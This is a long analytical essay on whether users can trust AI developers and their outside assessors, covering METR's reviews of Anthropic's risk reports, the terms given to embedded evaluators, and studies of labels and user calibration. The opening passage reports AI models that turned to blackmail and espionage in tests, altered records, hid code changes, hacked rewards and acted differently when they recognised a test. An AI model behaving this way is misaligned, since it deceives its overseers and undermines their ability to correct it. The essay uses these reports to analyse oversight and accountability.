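Developers can also fix the failures they know about without fixing their cause. In earlier experiments, researchers found that leading models would resort to blackmail and corporate espionage in fictional scenarios. Anthropic later reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but a follow-up on its Alignment Science Blog describes further kinds of misbehaviour, including altering records, hiding a change to computer code and mislabelling a transcript. Similarly, Anthropic tried its new protections on the cases it disclosed in October, and they blocked every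 one. That is good evidence about those cases but much weaker evidence about cases it hasn't found. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that developers and researchers discovered most known examples of reward hacking in leading systems only after it had happened.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Manzini and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case of a company betraying its customers' trust. The company's diesel cars had software that detected official tests and cut emissions only while they lasted, so the results did not show how the cars ran on the road. An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. One of OpenAI's proposed guidelines is for developers to track whether models recognise tests.

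Bad results can also mislead users. In the four break-ins, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products. A user who judged her own assistant by these incidents might be too pessimistic.

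We often infer people's motives from their past conduct and use those motives to predict how they will act in new situations. For example, you can expect a neighbour who wishes you well to deal with a burst pipe even if her contract never mentioned it. Knowing why an AI assistant behaved well would similarly help users predict what it will do in new situations. Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, but that text may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour. OpenAI concludes from its tests of GPT-6 Astra that developers need ways to check a model's alignment besides reading its chain of thought.

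## Who vouches for the evidence?

Nearly everything users know about an AI developer's safeguards comes from the developer or from outsiders the developer gave access to. A user who doubts the developer can look for an outside audit, but then she has to decide whether to believe the auditor.

### The regress of guarantees

In the BBC's text of her first 2002 lecture, O'Neill argues that any guarantee is useless unless it leads to a source we trust, and that a series of guarantees "is no better for being longer" unless it ends in such a source. Suppose the travel assistant's developer promises that hotels can't pay for recommendations. If you doubt the promise, an auditor's certificate may help. If you doubt the auditor, you can look for a certificate from whoever licenses auditors. Each new guarantee moves your trust to someone else, and eventually you have to accept one that has no other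 guarantee behind it.

O'Neill connects this with the old question of who will guard the guardians, which she thinks has no complete answer. But she doesn't think the lack of a perfect guarantee is a good reason to withhold trust.

The argument shows that some trust always remains, but not how much. Suppose the travel user thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the strict auditor is corrupt and passes every assistant. Trustworthy assistants would then pass 96 percent of the time and untrustworthy ones 44 percent, so an assistant that passed would have about a 92.5 percent chance of being trustworthy. Her expected loss would be about $13.50, compared with $9.50 if she were sure of the auditor and $27 with no audit. She should use the assistant unless she puts the chance of corruption above about 45 percent. The certificate can therefore be worth having even if she seriously doubts the auditor.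 But she needs some estimate of the auditor's honesty, and she may know even less about the auditor than about the developer.

### The guardians of trust

The sociologist Susan Shapiro's worry about insurance against dishonesty is part of a wider argument. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), she asked how societies control people who act for strangers, as a fund manager does for pensioners who will never meet her. Societies use what Shapiro calls guardians of trust, which include procedural rules, limits on who may enter a profession, policing, and insurance-like arrangements. Shapiro sees a paradox here, because the guardians must themselves be trusted. Like insurance, the other guardians can create new opportunities for abuse and encourage worse performance. When they fail, people often respond by extending even more trust, which Shapiro compares to throwing good money after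 bad.

Suppose an auditor passes an assistant that turns out to favour hotels that pay, and the government sets up a board to supervise auditors. Users then depend on the developer, the auditor and the board, and a dishonest developer has one more body to influence. O'Neill's argument implies only that the board is useless if nobody can trust it, but Shapiro's implies that it could make things worse. Neither argument shows that it will make things worse. The board might catch what the auditor missed if it retests a random sample of assistants, but probably not if it only reads the auditor's paperwork.

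Developers also have to trust the organisations that evaluate them. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds a developer's secrets is still an attractive target, so developers can have good reasons to limit what they share with it.

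### Where the regress can stop

A chain of guarantees can end in something the user can check for herself. If the travel assistant tells her that a room costs $140 a night, she can look at the hotel's own website, so it hardly matters who vouches for the assistant. Jesudason would point out that this check is uncertain too, but it is much less so than a stranger's word. It works because the fault would be visible to her, she can recognise the right answer, and looking takes less effort than planning the trip herself. She couldn't detect favouritism this way, because each hotel the assistant recommends may be decent and the pattern might appear only across thousands of other people's bookings. A consumer group could collect those bookings and look for the pattern. The user would then have to trust the group, although anyone with the same records could repeat its calculations.

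Several independent assessors are also harder to corrupt than one. If each of three assessors has a one in five chance of hiding a fault, independently of the others, the chance that all three hide it is less than 1 percent. But if the developer pays all three, a single threat to stop paying could silence them all. If the chance of that is one in ten, adding more assessors cannot bring the risk below one in ten.

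Assessors who are independent of each other can check each other's work only if they examine the same risks. A developer that asks one group about biological weapons and another about misalignment has only one check on each risk. Assessors also need separate evidence, because two people who read the same misleading report will probably make the same mistake. An honest assessor can expose the others only if they are free to publish.

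Another reply is that an assessor may have less to gain than the developer from deceiving users. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded through donations and accepts no compensation for its work. It therefore earns nothing when someone subscribes to Claude. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But developers give it access to their models and tokens (the units of text that companies charge for), which it uses in its research. This reply works only if an assessor can manage without the developer's cooperation as well as its money.

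Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. With a pooled fund, a developer couldn't punish a critical assessor by withholding its fee. Accenture is large enough to manage without Anthropic's money, but it also earns money helping businesses and governments use AI, so finding leading models unsafe might hurt that business.

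In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

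Friends of a company's staff may interpret ambiguous evidence charitably even if they wouldn't lie for them, and evidence about misalignment is often ambiguous. METR's record gives some reason to think it can resist this pressure. In May 2026, it published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concludes that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. An assessor that mainly wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have published that. Still, a company can tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than a finding that it should stop using a model.

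### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that it could probably mitigate catastrophic harm from less pervasive kinds. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Someone who wonders whether Claude is misaligned can't put much weight on Claude's opinion, so the outside review matters more.

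Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

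Suppose an inspector tells you that your neighbour is unlikely to burgle your house, mainly because she can't pick locks. You can go away without worrying, but you have learned very little about her character, and you will want another inspection if she learns how.

Similarly, METR's agreement should make a reader somewhat more confident that the July models posed little risk. It is much weaker evidence that later models are safe, because developers are working to make models more capable. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. A reader who was reassured by Anthropic's alignment training should be less confident than before, even though METR agreed with the company's conclusion.

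Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring, even if every sentence they read was true. The same could easily happen with other developers' reports, because removing details of weak safeguards, even to keep them from attackers, can make the remaining evidence look better than the whole. This is a reason to discount such reports a little, especially when no outsider has seen the full version.

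She can't check METR's judgement about the examples, because she hasn't seen them. METR's reviewers describe their own work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning, but if the report had misdescribed a test, they would have had little chance of noticing. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its comments led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such a critical review, but when a developer has a veto, readers can't tell whether it has blocked other reviews that were more critical.

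METR had far more access for its next assessment. Over about 11 weeks, its staff studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind them, so readers could see much less of what METR saw than in the previous assessment.

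ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence of the redactions by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints, in German, a statement in which METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. McCandlish may well be right about the danger, but to find out, readers have to ask someone who has seen the evidence.

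### Would it help to publish everything?

O'Neill distinguishes publishing information from enabling people to judge it. The travel assistant's developer could release the records of ten million bookings without helping the user judge the assistant's recommendations. It would help her more to see the rejected hotels and their prices next to each recommendation, and to be able to ask why the assistant rejected them. Pamuk similarly argues in *Beyond Transparency* that transparency about the algorithms governments use promises to empower citizens but creates problematic relationships of dependence. If a government published the code of an algorithm that decides who gets a benefit, for instance, most applicants would need an expert to interpret it, and they couldn't easily tell whether the expert was right.

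Transparency may also change the work it is meant to reveal. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen develops O'Neill's complaint that transparency pushes people to conceal their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen thinks the result can be worse when experts are unwilling or unable to deceive, because they may then act only on reasons the public can understand. We need experts largely because they understand things we don't, so this deprives us of much of their expertise.

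An assistant might pass every published safety test while experienced testers still find its answers subtly evasive and want to delay its release. They couldn't easily explain why to someone who hasn't read thousands of such answers. If they had to justify the delay in public, they might invent a more presentable reason, which is the deception that worries O'Neill. Or they might release the assistant because its scores are good, in which case the demand for public reasons would have made users less safe.

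Nguyen's argument is about transparency toward the public, so it applies less to private review by other experts. The testers could show the evasive answers to METR's staff, who have read many others like them. But METR then has to explain its verdict to the public, and may feel the same pressure to prefer reasons outsiders can follow. Nguyen doesn't recommend secrecy, since transparency can expose bias and corruption. On this view, we need both trust and transparency, and combining them always involves a compromise.

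An assessor can make its judgement easier to evaluate without publishing everything behind it. In the November assessment, METR listed important pieces of evidence and indicated which ones it could discuss. Readers can therefore see where they are relying on METR's word, though they don't learn what the redacted evidence was.

### The terms on which assessors work

Anthropic and OpenAI now let some assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these assessors should see or how they should report it. Each company therefore negotiates the terms with its assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of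 trade secrets, but that Anthropic had recently become more open in its talks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's terms on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November. The table compares the two documents.

| | METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's first-tier assessors | OpenAI's four assessors |
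|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Enough for a narrow investigation, such as SecureBio's review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Each works within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they hide | Anthropic can withhold approval to publish | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
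| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and its practices | Needs Anthropic's approval | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic is also developing a middle tier of assessors, who will see less than METR but can publish without approval. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

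A right to question redactions is useful even though it reveals none of the hidden material. If METR says publicly that a redaction is broader than security requires, readers learn that an informed outsider disagrees with the company. METR could also disclose in its November review whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. If METR had no such rights, readers might not notice that anything was missing.

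Delays matter because developers replace their models quickly. METR's October and November reviews covered models from July, so they were about three and four months behind. If a developer delayed a review for much longer, users might learn about a model's risks only after they had stopped using it. Some delays are still justified, for example while a company repairs a fault that attackers could exploit.

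An agreed scope can be a sensible way to divide the work, but it also lets a developer steer assessors away from a problem. OpenAI's four assessors separately check the same question only if their scopes overlap. If each scope is public, readers can at least see which questions nobody has examined.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. That rules out some obvious conflicts, but Reuters notes that experts also worry because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a government regulator has authority over a bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. This is a fair objection to calling METR a regulator, but a weaker reason to dismiss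 its reports, because METR can still report what it sees. Anthropic would also look bad if it expelled METR after a critical report, as long as METR was free to tell people why it left.

### What staff can tell an assessor

Even an assessor with broad access needs employees to explain what the documents mean and what they leave out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. Employees are likely to be less open if they think they could lose their jobs for talking to an assessor.

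On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

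Readers of the two accounts can't tell which is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Even if OpenAI applied a reasonable policy correctly, other employees might become more cautious. Someone who isn't sure what the policy covers may tell METR only what a manager has already approved. METR would then hear fewer concerns, and couldn't easily tell whether staff had fewer or were withholding them.

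On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would protect employees from the disapproval of a manager in the room. A developer would also have to put in writing what employees may tell an assessor, to protect them from a later investigation.

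## Do users respond to evidence of trustworthiness as the claim assumes?

Manzini and colleagues say that evidence of safeguards would make users more confident that their expectations are well placed. Even if the assessor is honest, this claim assumes that users will come across the evidence, understand it, and adjust their trust toward what the assistant and its developer deserve.

If users don't respond to evidence of trustworthiness as the claim assumes, Manzini and colleagues could still say that the evidence would justify more confidence, whether or not users felt it. But publishing the evidence would then do little for most people who depend on AI assistants.

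### Calibration, overreliance and underreliance

Psychologists call trust "calibrated" when it matches how trustworthy a system is. Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance is ignoring it when it is right.

Suppose the travel assistant recommends 100 hotels, and 70 of them would suit the user. Anna and Ben each accept 70 of the recommendations.

| | Good hotels accepted | Bad hotels accepted | Good hotels rejected | Bad hotels rejected | Mistakes |
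|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 65 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Ben | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 42 |

Anna can usually spot a bad hotel among an assistant's recommendations, whereas Ben might as well be choosing at random. Yet both seem well calibrated, because each accepts 70 percent of the recommendations and the assistant is right 70 percent of the time.

Now suppose Ben notices the assistant's safety badge and starts accepting 90 percent of its recommendations, still at random. His mistakes fall from 42 to 34. If only 40 of the hotels had been suitable, the same change would have raised his mistakes from 54 to 58. The badge makes him trust the assistant more in both cases, but it reduces his mistakes only if most of the recommendations are suitable.

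An experiment doesn't support the claim about safeguards just by finding that people trust a system more after seeing a badge. It would also have to show that trust rose more for better systems, which is Jacovi and Miller's test of warranted trust, or that people made better decisions.

### How evidence reaches a user

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a Trustworthiness Assessment Model. Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues, which can be anything from a published error rate to a company logo. According to the model, their judgement is accurate only if the cues are available and relevant, meaning that they vary with trustworthiness, and if users notice them and give them the right weight.

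The strict audit of the travel assistant is relevant because most untrustworthy assistants fail it, and the result becomes available when the developer publishes it. A user may still miss the result if the only link to it is in small grey type at the bottom of a page. If she notices it, she may give it too much weight because she thinks the audit covers the security of her passport details, or too little because she assumes every assistant passes.

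People also use cues that aren't relevant to trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a humanlike manner, which can make people trust a machine more, even though a designer could give a bad system the same manner.

In this model, how trustworthy a system is also depends on what the user needs from it. Suppose a program recognises skin cancer correctly 95 percent of the time on light skin and 80 percent of the time on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both want at least 90 percent accuracy, they should reach different conclusions about the program. A label that called it trustworthy would mislead the patient with dark skin.

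Schlicker and colleagues call labels, audits and other people's reviews secondary cues, because they pass on someone else's assessment. Secondary cues save users a lot of work, but they carry over the assessor's standards and mistakes. Their model is conceptual, so it can show where evidence might get lost before it reaches a user, but not how often that happens.

### Labels and certificates

People say that assurances would affect their trust. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Eighty-three percent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that came with assurances such as accuracy monitoring, human oversight or legal rules. Independent third-party assurance was the least popular kind, but 74 percent still said it would make a difference.

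The same survey suggests that many people never receive such evidence. 83 percent said they didn't know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Yet 43 percent thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate, so many of them must have thought so without knowing of any.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether assurances have the effect people expect. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group had an AI adviser with no assurance, a second had an AI adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars, a third had an AI adviser with a formal proof, and a fourth had a certified human adviser. A formal proof is in principle the strongest evidence available. It can show, for example,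 that a program will recommend a low-risk portfolio to every cautious client, whatever else the client enters.

| | AI, no assurance | AI, TÜV certificate | AI, formal proof | Certified human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |
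| Feeling of knowing how the adviser works (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |

Chance could easily have produced the differences in trust and investment between the three AI advisers, although the higher median investment with the proof may be worth studying further. The only clear effect was that people whose adviser came with a proof felt they knew more about how it worked than people whose adviser had no assurance. Participants had received only a brief explanation of formal verification, so this feeling may not have reflected much understanding.

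Graham might reply that the certificate and the proof gave people confidence rather than trust. But the questionnaire asked whether people could depend on the adviser, which covers both confidence and trust, and a separate rating of dependability was almost identical for the three AI advisers.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the result. Participants had no real money at stake. They also read descriptions that stated what each assurance left out, for instance that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. A real company would be unlikely to put that warning next to its badge, and a badge without it might have had more effect.

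Earlier research on labels is mixed. According to Tausch and colleagues, some studies of online shops found that seals raised customers' trust, others found no effect, and a 2024 study of AI certification labels also found no effect. One proposed explanation is that seals help only websites that people would otherwise doubt. That could explain why some labels had no effect, but trust in the AI advisers averaged about 3.1 out of 5, which left plenty of room for it to rise.

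A seal can increase trust and still mislead people. In 1999, researchers found that a web seal meant to certify a company's security and business practices instead raised people's expectations of its products. Customers who trusted the company more because of the seal were relying on product quality that nobody had checked.

Dorsch and Deroy found a similar problem in their 2025 paper, *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them about AI that assists drivers. The choice of word had no significant effect on whom people blamed for accidents, how confident they would feel when driving, or how willing they were to use the technology. But people who had read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to agree that such systems would be easy to learn and that they "care about our well-being".

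The result for ease of learning is weak. Dorsch and Deroy analysed eight questions separately, and if the questions are independent, the chance that at least one will seem significant by luck is about one in three. The result for caring is statistically much stronger, but the guidelines for trustworthy AI had said that it should care about ethical norms, so participants may have been repeating what they had read. Every participant saw one of the two labels, so the experiment can't show how either compares with no label.

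If the effect on caring is real, it is a reason to avoid the word "trustworthy". A driver who thinks her car cares about her has been misled, and may pay less attention to the road. Graham and colleagues had a similar worry about "trusted" research environments.

The psychologist Nicolas Scharowski is more optimistic about labels. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that certification labels could show users that qualified auditors have examined an AI system, and concludes from his own research that labels could increase warranted trust. He also argues that people should trust AI more only where it deserves it, and should keep some distrust of AI that doesn't. Whether a label helps with this depends largely on the auditors, because if bad systems can easily get the label, users who respond to it will be worse off than users who ignore it.

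Label designers also have to decide how much information to include. Some interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. One also wanted a central body to control labels so that companies couldn't invent their own. A simple badge is easier to notice than a table of error rates, but a patient with dark skin couldn't learn from it that a program works less well for her.

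None of these experiments involved reading a system card, a safety case or an outside assessor's review. Those documents are longer and harder to understand than a label, so most users would probably respond to them even less. Specialists, such as regulators or a company's software buyers, are more likely to be able to make good use of them. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers might respond to formal proofs when customers don't.

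### Learning from results

People learn more from what they see a system do than from what they read about it. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies published between 2019 and 2022 in which a few personal experiences influenced lay people more than the results of large-scale tests.

In the second part of the experiment by Tausch and colleagues, after five imaginary years, half of the participants learned that their investments had gained 10 percent a year, and the other half learned that theirs had lost 3 percent a year. The gap in trust between the groups was 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss.

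The researchers had told participants that market conditions were partly responsible for the results, and had chosen at random who would hear about a gain. A gain was therefore some evidence of a good strategy, but much weaker evidence than participants thought. Their trust changed a great deal, but did not become much better matched to whether it was deserved.

Results are a particularly poor guide to rare failures. Suppose one travel assistant gets 1 booking in 100 wrong and another gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. After 20 bookings, about 82 percent of the first assistant's users and 98 percent of the second's will have had no trouble. Most users of both will form the same favourable opinion, although one assistant fails ten times as often. Published tests on thousands of bookings could distinguish the two, but people tend to underrate this kind of evidence. As assistants fail less often, users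 will learn less and less from personal experience about which one is safer. They also learn almost nothing from it about hidden favouritism.

In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Draper and colleagues (2026) studied how people react when a safeguard catches a mistake. Seventy-seven people played students whose human adviser was planning their courses. Some advisers worked alone. Others asked an AI to check the plan, or worked with an AI that monitored them automatically. In some versions, the adviser made a mistake and the AI caught it, so every student got a valid plan.

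Mistakes still lowered people's opinion of the adviser, mainly when the adviser had asked the AI for a check. On a scale from 1 to 7, students' willingness to use the adviser again averaged 6.36 when the adviser worked alone without error and 4.69 when the adviser asked for a check and the AI found a mistake. When an automatic check found the mistake, the average was 5.27, which didn't differ significantly from the other groups' averages. Trust in the AI, and in the adviser and AI as a team, didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

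Asking for a check is a sign of care, and the check protected the student, though it is also reasonable to think less of an adviser who makes a mistake. Kim and colleagues recommend automatic checks, partly because they seem to damage the adviser's reputation less, but such checks wouldn't necessarily help students judge advisers. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed fairly large effects, including any increase in trust in the AI that caught the mistake.

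If people react similarly to AI developers, a developer that searches hard for faults and publishes them could lose users to one that searches less. The first developer's disclosures would be evidence of honesty, as with the incidents Anthropic reported in October, but users might notice only the faults. The experiment involved a human adviser and a single meeting, so it can only suggest this possibility.

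### Can information improve people's decisions?

The best evidence that it can comes from *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), which measured whether people followed an AI at the right times. Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence level, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

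The AI was a simulation, so the researchers could control how often it was right. In one version it was right 71 percent of the time and its stated confidence was accurate. In another, which only the lay people used, it was right 64 percent of the time and overstated its confidence.

Too much or too little trust in the AI often led doctors to make mistakes. When doctors had high trust, they accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when their trust was lower. When they had low trust, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

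Srinivasan and Thomason then adapted the AI to each person's latest trust rating. When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. This reduced inappropriate reliance (overreliance and underreliance combined) by 9 to 38 percent at those times. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, and inappropriate reliance fell by 19 to 36 percent. People's final decisions also became more accurate in both cases.

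Giving everyone an explanation every time worked less well, and in the medical task, constant supporting explanations made decisions less accurate. The same information can therefore help someone who is too suspicious and harm someone who is already too trusting. A developer that publishes one reassuring document for all its users can't adjust it to how much each user already trusts the AI.

These results show people relying on the AI more appropriately, but they support the claim about safeguards only indirectly. The explanations were about individual answers, not audits or the developer's conduct. The researchers also had a language model write a supporting explanation for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, so an explanation wasn't evidence that the AI was right. A weak explanation might have revealed a wrong answer, but some of the benefit probably came from countering people's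 existing bias and making them stop to think. When trust was high, making people wait 10 seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance.

Each group had only 30 lay people or 20 doctors. The method would also be hard to use outside a laboratory, because it depends on people reporting their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's behaviour instead, but couldn't do it accurately enough.

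### Using AI without trusting it

Many people use AI systems they say they don't trust. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66 percent used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports on a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults, conducted from 19 to 23 March (Newsmax, *Quinnipiac Poll*, 2026). In that poll, 51 percent used AI for research, up from 37 percent in April 2025. Only 21 percent trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, which was virtually unchanged.

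Being concerned about AI also seems to make little difference to whether people use it. Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* reports figures that the polling company YouGov published in October 2026. Of the Americans with at least one concern about AI, 55 percent used it every week, compared with 61 percent of those with none. Nearly half of all respondents said they lacked trust in AI companies.

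This isn't necessarily inconsistent. People trust others with particular tasks, and someone who trusts a chatbot to suggest recipes but not to interpret her blood test could sensibly say she trusts it some of the time. Under Coleman's rule, people can also use something they think is quite likely to fail, as long as they lose little when it does. If a good answer saves ten minutes and a bad one wastes five, it is worth asking a chatbot that is right only 40 percent of the time. Quick checks also make it safer to use an assistant that people doubt, which may be why many are content to use one.

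Other users have little choice about using AI. AI-written answers now appear in products people already use, and half of the employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues feared being left behind if they didn't use AI at work.

Saying they don't trust AI in general doesn't seem to stop people from relying too much on particular answers. Two in three employees admitted relying on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

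Gillespie and colleagues also found that people who thought existing safeguards were adequate, and who had confidence in the organisations using AI, were much more likely to trust it. These beliefs predicted trust better than knowledge of AI or worry about its risks did. This fits the idea that safeguards build trust, but trust could also make people think the safeguards are adequate, since someone who already trusts AI has little reason to think the rules are too weak. Confidence that companies will use AI in the public interest is also so close to trust in AI that we would expect the two to go together.

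In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 percent, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 54 to 67 percent. The researchers think people may have learned more about what AI can and can't do. If so, their trust may have become better placed as it fell. The survey can't confirm this, because it measured people's attitudes but not how well the systems they used performed.

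The weak link between trust and use also gives developers less commercial reason to produce evidence that would be hard to fake. If worried people use AI almost as often as everyone else, a developer loses few customers by failing to reassure them.
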